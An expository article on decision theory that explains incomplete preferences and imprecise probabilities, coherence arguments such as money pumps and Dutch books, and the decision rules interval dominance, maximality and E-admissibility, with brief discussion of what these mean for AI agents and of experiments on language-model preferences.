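# Decision rules for imprecise beliefs and incomplete preferences, and whether they escape coherence arguments

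## Expected utility, the completeness axiom and coherence arguments

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, should choose given what it believes and wants. In the standard version, expected utility theory, the agent has a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome. An outcome's utility is a number for how good it is by the agent's own standards. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

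Hardly anyone has such numbers in mind. Defenders of the theory therefore start from preferences and prove that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if it had the numbers. One of these conditions, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. But people often cannot rank two careers, and evidence is often too thin to support a single probability. An agent in that position needs some other way to choose, and critics argue that the alternatives will, or at least may, leave it worse off by its own standards.

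### The axioms and the theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known set of conditions in 1944. Their options are lotteries, which are probability distributions over a fixed stock of outcomes. Write X ≽ Y when the agent finds X at least as preferable as Y (a weak preference). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the four axioms come to this:

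- Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Continuity: if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good, for the agent, as Y.
- Independence: if X ≽ Y, then a gamble between X and some third lottery Z is at least as good as the same gamble with Y in place of X.

People accept a small risk of death when they cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. This supports continuity even when X is ten dollars and Z is death, a case where the axiom can sound wrong.

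Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. For a lottery that yields outcome oₖ with probability pₖ, the expected utility is the sum of pₖ·u(oₖ). The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so au + b represents the same preferences as u whenever a > 0.

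The encyclopedia entry uses an example to show how utilities are derived from preferences. Someone likes a holiday in Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Amsterdam is assigned utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. Bangkok's utility is then the chance of Cardiff in the lottery between those two cities that the person finds exactly as good as Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4.

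All of this depends on there being a break-even point, and the economist Robert Aumann doubted that there always is one. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), he imagines someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the lottery when the chances are swapped. Somewhere in between, the person stops preferring the cocoa, but they may be unwilling to say where, and Aumann asks whether rationality requires them to decide.

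### A lawyer, a poet and one dollar

A graduate could become a lawyer at a known salary (L) or a poet (P). She has thought hard about the choice and knows what each life would be like. Her attitude depends on whether she finds L at least as preferable as P, and whether she finds P at least as preferable as L. If only the first holds, she strictly prefers L (written L ≻ P), and if only the second holds, she strictly prefers P (P ≻ L). If both hold, she is indifferent, and if neither holds, she has a preferential gap. Completeness is the condition that preferential gaps never occur.

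From the outside, a gap and indifference look alike, since in both cases the graduate might choose either career. A small improvement distinguishes them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. Adding one dollar to the lawyer's salary gives an improved career, L+, called a sweetening of L, which the graduate certainly prefers to L. If she were indifferent between L and P, she would prefer L+ to P. But she still has no preference between L+ and P, so she has a gap between L and P.

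A large enough raise might still decide her. A gap persists despite some sweeteners and some sourings (slight worsenings, such as L−, the same job at a dollar less), but not all of them. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) includes this insensitivity in the definition of a gap, with good reason. Completeness has practical content only because a change as small as a dollar fails to tip the choice. Otherwise, every indifference of an ordinary expected utility maximiser could be relabelled as a gap without changing the agent's conduct.

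No single utility function can represent the graduate's preferences. She prefers L+ to L, but has a gap between L and P and another between L+ and P. Suppose that a utility function u represents her lack of a preference by equal numbers. Then u(L) = u(P) and u(L+) = u(P), so u(L+) = u(L), although she prefers L+ to L. If u instead gives L and P different numbers, it ranks one above the other, and she has no such preference. Given any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so any ranking by a real-valued utility function is complete.

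Aumann showed that a weaker kind of representation is still possible, in which a function gives X a higher number than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y, but a higher number doesn't imply a preference. For example, a function that assigns 10 to L, 10.01 to L+ and 50 to P respects her one strict preference, for L+ over L, and so does a function that assigns 2 to P instead. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, recover a full representation by using a set of utility functions instead of one.

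Many philosophers think that rationality constrains the judgements an agent has but does not require it to have a judgement about everything. But most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require preferences to be coherently extendible, meaning that it must be possible to fill in the gaps without violating the other requirements, especially transitivity. The graduate meets this condition because several functions fit her preferences. She could rank poetry above both legal careers, below both, or even between them, though they differ by only one dollar. Her lack of preference is harder to interpret as indifference, because being indifferent between L and P and between P and L+ while preferring L+ to L violates transitivity.

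### Whether the gaps are real

The example derives from one by the philosopher Joseph Raz about choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the preference version of the argument is older. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, Duncan Luce presented it in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. Ruth Chang later named it the Small Improvement Argument.

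Raz concluded that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, which is a claim about value. John Broome and others reply that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", so it is merely indeterminate which career is better. Chang holds that the two careers are "on a par", a fourth way of comparing alongside better, worse and equal. Others hold that one career is better but we cannot tell which.

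These replies are weaker against preferential gaps than against incommensurable values, because a gap is a fact about the agent's attitudes, whatever the truth about the careers. Being unsure which career is better does not produce a gap if the agent has a precise probability for each possibility, because the agent can then take an average, and an extra dollar changes that average.

Ignorance does produce a gap in preferences when the probabilities are imprecise. Suppose the graduate can put everything she cares about on one scale. Law is worth 40 for certain, and poetry is worth 100 if she finds readers and 0 if not. Her evidence is poor and supports any probability of finding readers between 0.3 and 0.6, so the expected value of poetry runs from 30 to 60. Law falls inside that range, and still does if an extra dollar raises its value to 40.01. If she prefers one option only when every probability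 she takes seriously favours it, she has a gap even though her values are commensurable. With a single probability of 0.4, the two careers would tie at 40, and the extra dollar would make law better.

Gaps in an agent's preferences have two sources, imprecise beliefs and incommensurable values, and an agent may have both. Economists call the first indecisiveness in beliefs and the second indecisiveness in tastes.

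One can also deny that gaps exist by adopting the theory of revealed preference, which is popular among economists and treats a preference as nothing more than a choice or a disposition to choose. Agents always choose something, even if only to walk away, so their preferences are automatically complete. Most philosophers instead take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, so an agent can choose between two options without having a preference about them. Even someone who looks only at behaviour has reason to hesitate before denying gaps. Suppose an agent always chooses L+ over L, but its choices vary between L and P and between L+ and P. Neither strict preference nor indifference fits this pattern very well.

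### From Aumann to artificial agents

The formal study of incomplete preferences starts with Aumann, who built a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory without the completeness axiom. Removing the axiom was not trivial, and in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the original theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference order, or under a stronger form of the paper's Archimedean assumption, which is related to continuity.

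In books published in 1986 and 1991 respectively, Isaac Levi and Peter Walley worked out how to reason and choose with sets of probabilities, and most of the rules now in use come from them or their critics. Mathematical work on incomplete preferences also continues. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) starts from Aumann's remark that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, and derives a family of utility functions for agents whose preferences are incomplete.

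Since 2023 the axiom has also been central to a dispute about artificial agents. Writers on AI safety had argued for more than a decade that a sufficiently capable machine will maximise expected utility, because otherwise it would throw away things it values. Critics answered that no theorem proves this. Some of them also proposed incomplete preferences as a safety measure, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) is a recent paper in support of that proposal.

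### Theorems and coherence arguments

The critics' point depends on von Neumann and Morgenstern's result being a representation theorem, which establishes that a utility function exists if and only if the axioms hold. Since the theorem does not involve trades or losses, it shows that nobody can describe the graduate as maximising expected utility, but not whether she will come to any harm.

A coherence argument is an attempt to show that violating an axiom is harmful, because an agent who does so will, or may, choose a sequence of actions that is worse by its own standards. Gustafsson opens with a story about a professor in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. Starting with the full professorship, the professor pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant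 post, $20 more for the associate post, and another $20 to get the full professorship back. The professor ends up in the same job with $60 less. This is a money pump, and it works because the professor's preferences form a cycle. The graduate's preferences don't, so a pump against her has to work differently.

Other famous results do not establish completeness either. Savage's theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities, assumes completeness in its first axiom. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they show only that degrees of belief should obey the probability calculus. The complete class theorem equates undominated policies with those that maximise expected utility under some probability distribution, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

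The line between theorem and argument is arguably artificial, since anyone can turn an argument into a theorem by stating its premises as assumptions. But doing so shows where completeness is assumed. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch from one state of the world to another, and no round trip ever costs it money overall. If it would pay to switch from a first state to a second, and from the second to a third, then it would not pay to switch from the third back to the first, because otherwise the round trip would cost it money. This is a real theorem about avoiding loss, but it assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every switch can already compare every pair of states.

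The important questions are therefore which premises a coherence argument rests on and whether they are true. Gustafsson lists these premises with unusual care. They include the principles that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free, and that only the options still open should bear on a choice. Completeness is one of four axioms, but it matters more to the book than that suggests, because the argument for transitivity builds on the argument for completeness. Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump to support continuity.

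### Requirement and prediction

A successful coherence argument for completeness could support either the claim that rationality requires complete preferences or the prediction that capable agents will have them.

Gustafsson defends the completeness requirement against the complaint that no finite mind can rank every pair of options. He treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options when one compares them, much as a pocket calculator has a procedure for working out sums without storing them all. This answers the worry about the number of pairs, but not the case of the graduate, who has compared her options and found no ranking. The argument that she must have one therefore depends entirely on the money pump.

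The claim that rationality requires complete preferences needs only a possible money pump. Gustafsson says that the likelihood of meeting one is irrelevant, and that the parallel argument against cyclic preferences is not meant to show that they tend to have bad effects. By contrast, a prediction that agents will come to have complete preferences depends almost entirely on that likelihood, because an agent that is never offered the damaging sequence of trades is under no pressure to change. The prediction could also be true even if the claim about rationality is false, since training or competition might produce complete preferences that rationality doesn't require.

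People still confuse von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem with coherence arguments. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls it "the classical coherence theorem" and suggests that we should expect agents to behave as it describes because competition may weed out exploitable ones. The example is an agent that pays to trade around a cycle of preferences. This is a reasonable argument for transitivity, but it gives no reason to expect completeness, because an agent can leave some pairs of options unranked without having cyclic preferences.

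Experiments on language models test the prediction less directly than they seem to. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made models choose between pairs of outcomes. They found larger models more decisive and more consistent across rewordings, which they read as "a form of emerging completeness". But a model that is forced to choose cannot report that it finds two outcomes incomparable. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a better design, in which a model may answer "incomparable" and the answer counts against completeness. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect completeness for most models in choices between investment portfolios, but portfolios are all alike in kind, so models are unlikely to find them incomparable.

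In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) come closest to running a small-improvement test. They wrote 100 statements in seven versions each, from least to most choiceworthy, and had models compare every version with 30 unrelated statements. When the models compared two versions of the same statement, they ordered them correctly 97% of the time on average. A better version should win against an unrelated statement at least as often as a worse one does, but this held in only about 60% of cases, and in 80% for the best model. Larger models were not reliably better; in one family, the mid-sized model outperformed the largest.

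Ajavi and colleagues count each failure as incoherence, since the model seems to prefer A to B, A+ to A, and B to A+. They are right if every forced choice expresses a preference. But if the model has a gap between A and B, it may pick A over B on one occasion and B over A+ on another without contradicting itself, just as the graduate might. Sensitivity to wording would produce the same results, and we cannot tell from the experiment which explanation is correct. Failures were most common for statements about religion and personal freedom, where only about four in ten cases were ordered consistently, and least common for statements about saving lives and species, which is at least suggestive of gaps.

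## How imprecise beliefs and incomplete preferences are represented

Theorists represent preferential gaps with a set of probability distributions for imprecise beliefs, a set of utility functions for incommensurable values, or both. The agent weakly prefers X to Y when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's under every member of the set. If X has higher expected utility under some members and Y under others, the agent has a preferential gap between X and Y.

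### Buying and selling prices

Suppose an agent knows only that a bent coin lands heads with a chance between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent's credal set, the set of distributions that represents its beliefs, contains one distribution for every chance in that range. A ticket pays 1 unit of utility if the coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. The ticket's expected value ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, so the agent buys it for up to 0.3 and sells it for no less than 0.7. At 0.5 the agent does neither, because buying and selling each have a positive expected value under some of the distributions and a negative one under others.

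Peter Walley developed this way of describing beliefs in 1991, building on Bruno de Finetti's theory of fair prices. A gamble is any uncertain payoff measured in utility. An agent's lower prevision for a gamble is the highest price at which it will buy, here 0.3, and its upper prevision is the lowest price at which it will sell, here 0.7. An agent's buying prices for all gambles also determine its selling prices, because selling a gamble for 0.7 is the same transaction as buying its negative for −0.7.

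A gap between the two prices can express a distinction that a single probability cannot. De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, compare a coin that someone knows to be fair with a coin about which they know nothing. Nothing favours heads over tails in either case, and the only single probability that treats the two sides alike is 0.5. A Bayesian with symmetrical beliefs must therefore be indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails for both coins, even though only the evidence about the fair coin supports indifference.

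The less precise the belief about a coin, the more a bet on heads must be sweetened before it is better than a bet on tails. Each bet wins 1 unit if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. With the fair coin, adding 0.01 to the heads bet makes it better. With the bent coin, the expected value of the heads bet may be anywhere from 0.8 below to 0.8 above that of the tails bet, so neither is preferred until the sweetener reaches 0.8. With the wholly unknown coin, the sweetener has to reach 2, at which point the heads bet pays at least as much as the tails bet however the coin lands.

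A credal set can be a list of candidates for the agent's exact degree of belief in heads, which the agent hasn't managed to identify. De Cooman and Miranda point out that it can equally be a summary of what the agent is prepared to buy and sell, without assuming that an exact degree of belief exists, and that the mathematics is the same under both interpretations.

### Sure loss, coherence and natural extension

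If an agent will pay 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 on heads and 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 on tails, its prices are unreasonable, because buying both costs 1.2 and returns exactly 1. An agent's prices avoid sure loss if no combination of purchases guarantees a loss. Formally, let P̲(f) be the lower prevision of a gamble f. Then for any gambles f₁, …, fₙ and any stakes λᵢ ≥ 0, the sum of λᵢ(fᵢ − P̲(fᵢ)) must be at least zero in some state of the world.

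That is a weak condition. An agent that won't pay more than 0.5 for a guaranteed 1 unit satisfies it, as *Convex Imprecise Previsions* notes in arguing that more is needed. Coherence is stronger. Suppose our agent will pay 0.3 for a ticket on either side of the bent coin, and at most 5 for a gamble g that yields 10 on heads and 4 on tails. No set of purchases at these prices loses for certain. But g is equivalent to 4 units plus six tickets on heads, so an agent that will pay 0.3 per ticket is already committed to paying up to 4 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.8 for g, which contradicts its stated maximum of 5. An agent is coherent if no combination of other gambles it accepts can push up the highest price it has named for a gamble.

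Natural extension repairs such a list by assigning each gamble the highest price implied by the agent's stated prices. This raises the price of g from 5 to 5.8 and also supplies prices for gambles the agent has never considered. Natural extension exists whenever the stated prices avoid sure loss, and it leaves them unchanged exactly when they are coherent.

For an agent with a price for every gamble, coherence comes down to three conditions:

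- The price of a gamble is at least its lowest payoff.
- The price of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate prices.
- Multiplying a gamble by a non-negative number multiplies its price by the same number.

The second condition allows for imprecision. The agent pays 0.3 for a ticket on heads and 0.3 for a ticket on tails, but 1 for the two together, since one of them is certain to pay out 1. If the prices always add up exactly, the lower prevision is linear, meaning it is the expectation under a single probability distribution.

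Walley's central result, the lower envelope theorem, is that a lower prevision is coherent if and only if it is the lower envelope of a set of linear previsions. The price of each gamble is then its lowest expected value over this credal set. The expected value of g is 4 + 6p when the chance of heads is p. Over the range from 0.3 to 0.7, this is lowest at p = 0.3, where it is 5.8, the same price as in the argument from tickets. When there are finitely many states and prices, the two calculations agree because of duality in linear programming. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*, compute natural extension by searching either for the highest price that the agent's commitments support or for the distribution that gives the gamble its lowest expected value. If prices incur sure loss, no distribution is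 compatible with them. For example, no distribution satisfies prices that require heads and tails each to have a chance of at least 0.6.

Each coherent lower prevision corresponds to exactly one closed and convex credal set, where convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. But other sets can produce the same prices. For example, an agent who is sure that the chance of heads is either exactly 0.3 or exactly 0.7 has the same buying and selling prices as one who also allows every value in between, because the lowest and highest expected values always occur at 0.3 or 0.7. Some rules for choosing from a menu can still permit different choices for these two agents.

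### What a Dutch book argument needs

A Dutch book is a collection of bets that an agent accepts and that together guarantee it a loss. In the static version, the agent is offered all the bets at once. In de Finetti's argument, the agent names one price for each ticket, and an opponent then decides whether the agent buys or sells at that price. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if a coin lands heads and another pays 1 if it lands tails. If the agent prices each at 0.3, the opponent buys both for 0.6 and collects 1. If the two prices add up to more than 1, the opponent sells the agent both tickets. The agent avoids a guaranteed loss only if its prices are expectations under a single probability distribution.

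The agent with the bent coin avoids a sure loss because it never offered to sell at 0.3. If it buys both tickets, it pays 0.6 and receives 1. If it sells both, it receives at least 1.4 and pays 1. No other combination of bets guarantees a loss either. Every transaction the agent accepts has an expected value of at least zero under any distribution in its credal set, and so does any package of those transactions. A package that lost in every state would have a negative expected value. There is therefore no static Dutch book against this agent, and the Dutch book argument supports coherence but not precision.

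Precision requires the agent to name a single price at which it will both buy and sell. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) identifies linear previsions with this case, where the highest buying price equals the lowest selling price for every gamble. But requiring a single price assumes what the argument was meant to prove. Our agent has no preference between buying the ticket at 0.5 and selling it at 0.5, and De Cooman and Miranda show that any coherent agent whose two prices differ has such gaps. A rule that the agent must be willing to buy or to sell at every price is the completeness axiom applied to those pairs. One could defend the rule as a measuring device, since an agent under pressure will name some number. But it would then measure only what the agent does under pressure, which need not reflect a preference, just as the graduate who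 must pick a career will pick one even without preferring it to the others.

The Dutch book argument for coherence rests on a premise that one can reject, that an agent who accepts two bets separately will accept both together. This is false of most people when the stakes are money, because someone may be willing to risk half their savings once but not twice. Walley's theory avoids the problem by measuring payoffs on a linear scale, where values add up, such as tickets in a lottery for a single prize. Miranda and Zaffalon (2022), in *Nonlinear desirability theory*, trace the theory's conflict with the Allais paradox to this scale. The paradox is a pair of choices in which many people favor certainty in a way that violates the independence axiom. Miranda and Zaffalon's theory drops the linear scale and measures payoffs in money. The Dutch book argument is therefore stronger for an agent that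 already satisfies independence than for one that doesn't.

### One utility function, many beliefs

Prices compare a gamble with a fixed sum. The economist Truman Bewley extended the idea to comparisons between any two options in a paper that circulated in 1986 and was later published as *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002). "Knightian" refers to Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita 2025) gives the rule in its modern form. The agent has one utility function u and a set of distributions C, and it weakly prefers f to g if and only if the expected utility of f is at least that of g under every distribution in C.

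These Bewley preferences keep transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. They also keep part of completeness, since the agent can still rank any two options whose results don't depend on the uncertain event. The preferences determine the utility function up to the choice of zero and unit, as before, and determine C up to its closed convex hull.

Suppose that, instead of requiring unanimity, the agent weakly prefers f to g whenever f does at least as well under *some* distribution in the set. Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied these "justifiable preferences", which are complete because under any one distribution one of the two options must do at least as well as the other. But they are not transitive. With the bent coin, the agent weakly prefers 0.4 units for certain to the ticket (heads might have a chance of only 0.3), and the ticket to 0.6 units for certain (the chance might be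 0.7), yet it does not weakly prefer 0.4 units to 0.6. An agent with several distributions in its set can therefore make its preferences complete this way only by giving up transitivity, which most people find harder to give up than completeness.

Unanimity doesn't determine what the agent does when it has no preference. Bewley added inertia, the assumption that the agent stays with the status quo unless it prefers an alternative. With the same beliefs and values, the agent then refuses to sell the ticket for 0.5 if it owns it and refuses to buy it for 0.5 if it doesn't. The representation holds without inertia, which is an assumption about choice.

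### One set of probabilities, many utilities

In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that a theory without completeness was possible and would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not develop it. Dubra and colleagues, whose paper reached its final form in 2004, supplied the theorem. Their agent has a transitive preference relation over lotteries with known probabilities. The relation satisfies independence and continuity if and only if there is a closed convex set U of continuous utility functions such that

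p ≽ q exactly when E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under the lottery p. The theorem requires the set of prizes to be compact, as any finite set is, or any range of sums of money that includes its end points.

For the graduate, U can contain the two utility functions that each fitted her one strict preference, along with every mixture of them. Both assign 10 to L and 10.01 to L+, but one assigns 50 to P and the other 2. An even chance of L+ or P is better than an even chance of L or P by 0.005 under every function in U, so she prefers the first lottery even though she cannot fully rank the prizes. If each further dollar of salary adds 0.01, she can rank law against P once the raise reaches $4,000, because law is then worth at least 50, the most that any function in U assigns to P.

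An agent with incomplete preferences may lack the break-even gambles that von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom guarantees, so continuity has to be defined differently. Dubra and colleagues require that if each lottery in one convergent sequence is weakly preferred to its counterpart in another, the limit of the first is weakly preferred to the limit of the second. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) drops both continuity and transitivity, and shows that independence alone still yields a looser representation for lotteries over any set of outcomes.

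Preferences determine the set U less precisely than they determine a single utility function. One can rescale any member, add a constant to it, or add mixtures of members to the set, and the preferences stay the same. For example, adding a function that assigns 26 to poetry, halfway between the functions that assign 2 and 50, changes nothing, because whenever those two rank a pair of options the same way, the new function does too. The graduate's preferences therefore don't show whether she is torn between two definite views of poetry or has a spectrum of them.

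The results for beliefs and for values are symmetric, and *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) describes the geometry they share. Independence makes a preference between X and Y depend only on the difference X − Y. The differences for which the agent prefers X to Y form a cone, a set that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. Each function in the representing set corresponds to a flat boundary with the whole cone on one side. As the agent acquires preferences, the cone widens and fewer such boundaries are possible. When preferences are complete, the cone fills half the space and only one boundary remains.

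### Beliefs and values together

An agent's probabilities and utilities may both be indeterminate. The obvious way to represent this is with a set of probability distributions and a set of utility functions, allowing every combination. Nau observes that this arises naturally when an analyst elicits the two separately, but that it lacks a compelling basis in axioms. It also loses information about which probabilities go with which utilities. Suppose the graduate is torn between two outlooks, on a scale where her worst outcome is worth 0 and her best is worth 1. On the first, she has a 0.2 chance of finding readers and being read is worth 0.8, while on the second, the chance is 0.8 and the value is 0.2. If poetry without readers is worth 0, a poet's life is worth 0.16 on both outlooks, so she prefers a lottery with a 20% chance of her best outcome and an 80% chance of her worst. Allowing every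 combination would pair the high chance with the high value, making poetry worth 0.64, and she would no longer prefer the lottery.

*A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) represents preferences with a set of probability–utility pairs. The options are "horse lotteries", which yield a lottery ticket that depends on which state of the world occurs. The axioms keep independence, require strict preference to be transitive and irreflexive (nothing is preferred to itself), and adjust continuity to allow for gaps in the agent's preferences. Two further axioms make the value of a prize nearly independent of the state in which the agent receives it. Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) also uses sets of pairs, but in Richard Jeffrey's framework, where probabilities and desirabilities both attach to propositions.

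Averaging two probability-utility pairs can reverse a preference that both pairs support. The average of the graduate's two outlooks gives a 0.5 chance of readers and a value of 0.5 for being read. Poetry is then worth 0.25, which is more than the lottery, although both outlooks favor the lottery. Seidenfeld and colleagues report a general theorem. If two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, but agree on the order of at least two prizes, then only their own two pairs respect all the strict preferences they share. The representing set can therefore consist of isolated points, and the usual geometric proofs, which need convex sets, no longer work.

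Nau found that state-independence, the standard axiom for separating beliefs from values, guarantees less when preferences are incomplete. The axiom carries a preference between two prizes over from one event to all others, but an agent with incomplete preferences may have few such preferences to carry over. The axiom then guarantees only that at least one probability–utility pair fits the agent's preferences. In one of Nau's examples, every pair that fits the stated preferences gives one gamble an expected utility of at least 0.564, but the axioms establish a lower bound of only 0.5. A stronger axiom raises the bound to 0.564.

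Even then, the division between belief and value is partly a matter of convention. If prizes matter twice as much to an agent when it rains, this affects its choices exactly as doubling the odds of rain would. Nau concludes that preferences alone can never establish that the probabilities are the agent's true degrees of belief. The same problem arises with complete preferences, but when preferences are incomplete, they also may not reveal whether the gaps come from the agent's beliefs or its values. An agent that is unsure how likely rain is can have the same preferences as one that is unsure how much prizes matter in the rain.

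## Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility

An agent that cannot rank all its options still has to choose one. Three common rules exclude options based on the agent's beliefs and permit the rest. Interval dominance excludes the fewest options, maximality excludes more, and E-admissibility excludes the most.

### Five options on a bent coin

Let C be the agent's credal set, and let E_p(X) be the expected utility of option X under distribution p. The alternatives to X are the other options on the menu.

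- Interval dominance excludes X if X's highest expected utility over C is below the lowest expected utility of some alternative.
- Maximality excludes X if there is an alternative Y such that E_p(Y) > E_p(X) for every p in C.
- E-admissibility permits X only if there is a p in C such that E_p(X) ≥ E_p(Y) for every alternative Y.

Levi proposed E-admissibility in 1974 (the E stands for "expectation"). Walley endorsed maximality in 1991. The name "maximality" comes from Amartya Sen's work on social choice.

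Take the bent coin again, with a chance of heads p anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and five options with payoffs in units of utility:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Rules that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 4 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | all three |
| g | 0 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.8 | all three |
| h | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | interval dominance, maximality |
| k | 3.9 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | interval dominance |
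| d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

Interval dominance uses only the two columns of expected utilities. The largest of the lowest values is 1.9, for h, so the rule excludes any option whose highest value is below 1.9, which is only d. Option k survives, although its utility is 0.1 lower than f's whichever way the coin lands. This is because the rule compares k's highest value, 2.7, with f's lowest, 1.2, even though no single distribution gives both values.

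One could exclude k by first removing any option that another option beats in every state, as Troffaes (2018) recommends in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*. But Troffaes also gives an example that this step doesn't remove, a gamble that pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. It remains because it does better than f on heads. Yet f has the higher expected utility whenever the chance of heads is below 0.75, which covers the whole credal set. Interval dominance still permits the gamble because its expected utility could be as high as 2.78.

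Maximality compares options in pairs, using the same distribution for both. It rules out k because f is 0.1 better at every value of p, and d because h is always better. It keeps h because neither f nor g beats h across the whole range of p. The expected utility of f is 4p, which is below h's 1.9 when p is under 0.475, and that of g is 4(1 − p), which is below 1.9 when p is over 0.525.

An option is E-admissible if some distribution makes it best on the menu. Option f is best when p, the chance of heads, is at least 0.5, and g is best when p is at most 0.5. The better of the two is worth at least 2 for every p, so h is never best and the rule excludes it.

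### Why each rule contains the next

Every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. An E-admissible option is best under some distribution, so no alternative beats it under every distribution, which makes it maximal.

Suppose that interval dominance excludes X because X's highest expected utility is below Y's lowest. Then E_p(X) < E_p(Y) for every p in the credal set, so maximality excludes X as well. Options h and k show that the converse of each inclusion is false.

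If the credal set has only one member, each option's lowest and highest expected utilities are equal. All three rules then exclude an option exactly when some alternative has a higher expected utility, which is the ordinary rule of expected utility theory. With a finite menu, none of the rules excludes every option, because each distribution in the set makes at least one option best, and none of the rules excludes such an option.

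The rules also give sensible results when the agent learns more. Troffaes points out that removing distributions from the credal set can only shrink the set of permitted options. For example, if the agent learns that the chance of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52, f and g are each worth at least 1.92, and even interval dominance excludes h.

In larger problems, a computer can apply each rule by linear programming. With n options, interval dominance takes about 2n linear programs to find each option's lowest and highest expected utility. Maximality takes n(n − 1) if one compares every option with every other in both directions. Nakharutai and colleagues halve that number by first sorting the options by expected utility under one distribution in the credal set, since an option can't beat one ranked above it under every distribution.

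*Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information* (Utkin and Augustin, 2005) gives a test for E-admissibility that needs one program per option. Each program searches the credal set for a distribution under which the option does at least as well as all the others. With 100 options, interval dominance takes about 200 programs, maximality at most 4,950, and E-admissibility 100, though the E-admissibility programs are larger. Troffaes suggested using interval dominance as a quick first pass before applying the stricter rules, but Nakharutai and colleagues found that this did not speed up their algorithm for maximality.

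### How a mixture removes h

Maximality lets the distribution change with the alternative, while E-admissibility requires a single distribution for all of them. An option is maximal if, for each alternative, there is some distribution under which it does at least as well. Here h is maximal because it does at least as well as f at 0.4 and at least as well as g at 0.6. It is not E-admissible, because no single distribution makes it do at least as well as every alternative. When the menu has only two options, each has only one alternative, so the two rules always agree.

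Suppose the agent can also toss a fair coin to choose between f and g. This mixture has an expected utility of ½ × 4p + ½ × 4(1 − p) = 2, whatever p is. That is 0.1 more than the expected utility of h under every distribution, so once the mixture is available, maximality and interval dominance exclude h too. The mixture is permissible under both of the stricter rules, maximality and E-admissibility, because it ties with f and g for best at p = 0.5.

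Walley proved in general that if the menu contains every mixture of its members, and the credal set is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex, then maximality and E-admissibility permit exactly the same options. For mixtures of finitely many options, one way to see why is to imagine a game in which the first player picks a mixture, an opponent picks a distribution from the credal set, and the first player wins the mixture's expected advantage over some option X.

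If X is not E-admissible, then under every distribution in the credal set, something on the menu beats it. Because the credal set is closed, the best option's lead over X has a smallest value, δ, which is above zero. Consider a game in which a player chooses an option or a mixture of options, and an opponent chooses a distribution. If the opponent moves first, the player can always beat X by at least δ. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the player can secure the same margin by moving first in a game of this kind. A single mixture therefore beats X by at least δ under every distribution, so maximality excludes X. For h, δ is 0.1 and the mixture is half f and half g.

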